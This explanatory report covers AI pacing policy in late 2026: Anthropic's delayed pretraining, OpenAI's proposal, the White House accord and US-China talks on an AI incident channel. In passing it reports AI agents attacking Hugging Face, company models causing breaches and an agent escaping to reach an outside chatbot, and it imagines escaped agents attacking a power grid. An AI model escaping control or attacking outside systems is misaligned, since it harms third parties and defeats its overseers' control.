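On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic would wait longer if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

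According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would erase almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss should be less than six weeks, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and expected them to recover some of the time.

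Anthropic also stopped using a new frontier model for research on its successors, except safety research, during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one new model every six weeks, the longer wait would typically limit its researchers to a model that one or two newer ones had already surpassed.

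This waiting period is one of five principles Amodei proposed for US law. The others are risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, and broader pacing of frontier AI. According to UA.News, the proposal would let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous and would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply.

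Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits loosening as safety methods improved. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without common standards, but Webtekno notes that they proposed no way to enforce such standards. OpenAI also suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this measure would be hard to compare across companies and that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The supporting data came from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders could not check it.

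### What prompted restraint

| Date in 2026 | Step | What came before it | Rivals' response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some work after its own models' breaches | Two weeks, with its largest run on hold until August 28 |
| September 12 | Anthropic promised access for evaluators | The Hugging Face attack and faster AI research | OpenAI made the same promise that day | Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November 30 |
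| Late September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent's escape and worrying internal tests | Google released four Gemini 4 models by November 18 | Unclear in early December |
| September 29 | Six companies signed the White House accord | The summer's incidents and Amodei's essay | All six accepted the same terms | No legal force |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | OpenAI published a proposal and pointed to its September pause | At least six weeks |

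Most of this restraint followed incidents, and none of the training pauses was part of an agreement between rivals. The companies' August pauses overlapped, but each company was dealing with its own failures, so the timing does not show that one copied the other.

The sequence partly supports the optimists' argument that gradual progress lets people learn from small failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed course after breaches that were far from catastrophic. But OpenAI's first correction was not enough. Its agent reached the outside chatbot only 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run.

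Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company can act before the next incident. It also conflicts with a simple reading of the February policy, since Amodei described rivals as close and delayed anyway. Anthropic may have decided the danger had become serious enough to justify letting rivals gain on it, or it may have felt unusually secure because of the acceleration METR had found. Outsiders cannot tell how large Anthropic thought its lead was.

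Commercial motives make the delay harder to interpret. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on November 19, according to UA.News, so it could afford to wait. A reputation for caution may also help it attract staff and customers. Amodei argues that such incentives can produce a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice.

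Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can lead by example in this way only while racing to superintelligence itself, which encourages others to race. Freedom Bunker quotes a different criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and exclude newcomers. He also asks who would control the regulator. Both objections give rivals a reason not to treat the delay as a model, though neither shows that it was insincere.

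### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments had also begun to discuss AI risks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. Four days later, after Xi met Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

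The Chinese State Council published almost the same terms the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by the end of November, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

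Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but by early December there was no clear public evidence that separate talks had taken place under the new dialogue or that the channel was working. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the summit.

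Ten weeks without a known meeting on AI does not mean the dialogue has failed, although AI systems can change a good deal in that time. The two countries' Board of Trade also started slowly. They agreed to create it in May, and it first met on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Shenzhen meeting did produce one apparent agreement. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the commitment. One would involve people in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other would require their involvement only before the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version could allow AI to choose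 targets without human involvement once an operation had begun.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The plan does not violate the agreement, but it shows how much the two countries could automate their militaries while keeping a person in charge of the largest decisions.

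Trump also said that both leaders favored at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At a press conference the next day, he announced "joint guardrails" and said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. A leader can therefore accept some cooperation on safety and still believe that the race has a winner.

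### What an incident channel would need

A channel for incidents could matter even if neither government slows down. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche, who warns that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it didn't order such an attack.

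The September announcements did not define an "incident". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to handle the notifications. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

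A government might hesitate to report an escape that revealed how capable its companies' best models were. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

### China's stated policy

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law.

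These statements favor safety and international rules, but none commits China to develop AI more slowly. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the chip restrictions that the United States introduced on November 16, three days before the presidents met.

At a forum in Hong Kong soon after Amodei's second essay, senior Chinese experts criticized the idea of a slowdown more openly. Gao Wen, who directs a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress in general. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He still wanted the two countries to agree on which incidents they must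 report. These remarks are not government policy, but they suggest that Amodei's appeal did not persuade some people who advise on it.

### Company rivalry and state rivalry

The restraint of 2026 came from two American companies, so it is weak evidence of how governments would behave. OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same legal system, so Congress could impose the same rules on both, and evaluators could work inside both. No authority has similar power over both the United States and China, and neither government had announced a pause in its own country's AI development by early December.

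Competition among American companies and competition with China also affect each other. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Bessent says American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models. But Amodei estimates that Anthropic's nearest competitors are American, so an agreement among American companies could remove much of the short-term pressure even if China promised nothing. The agreement would become less effective as it reduced the American lead over China.

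Two analysts give reasons to doubt that parity makes talks between governments easier. Chan argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the AI dialogue, although Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation. Both judgments concern only the US-China relationship, and nobody can observe what Trump and Xi would have agreed to with a wider or narrower gap.

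Two years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the danger, because even if the rivalry had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be about a 90 percent chance of two years without one. AI progress in that period was not always steady or visible either. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
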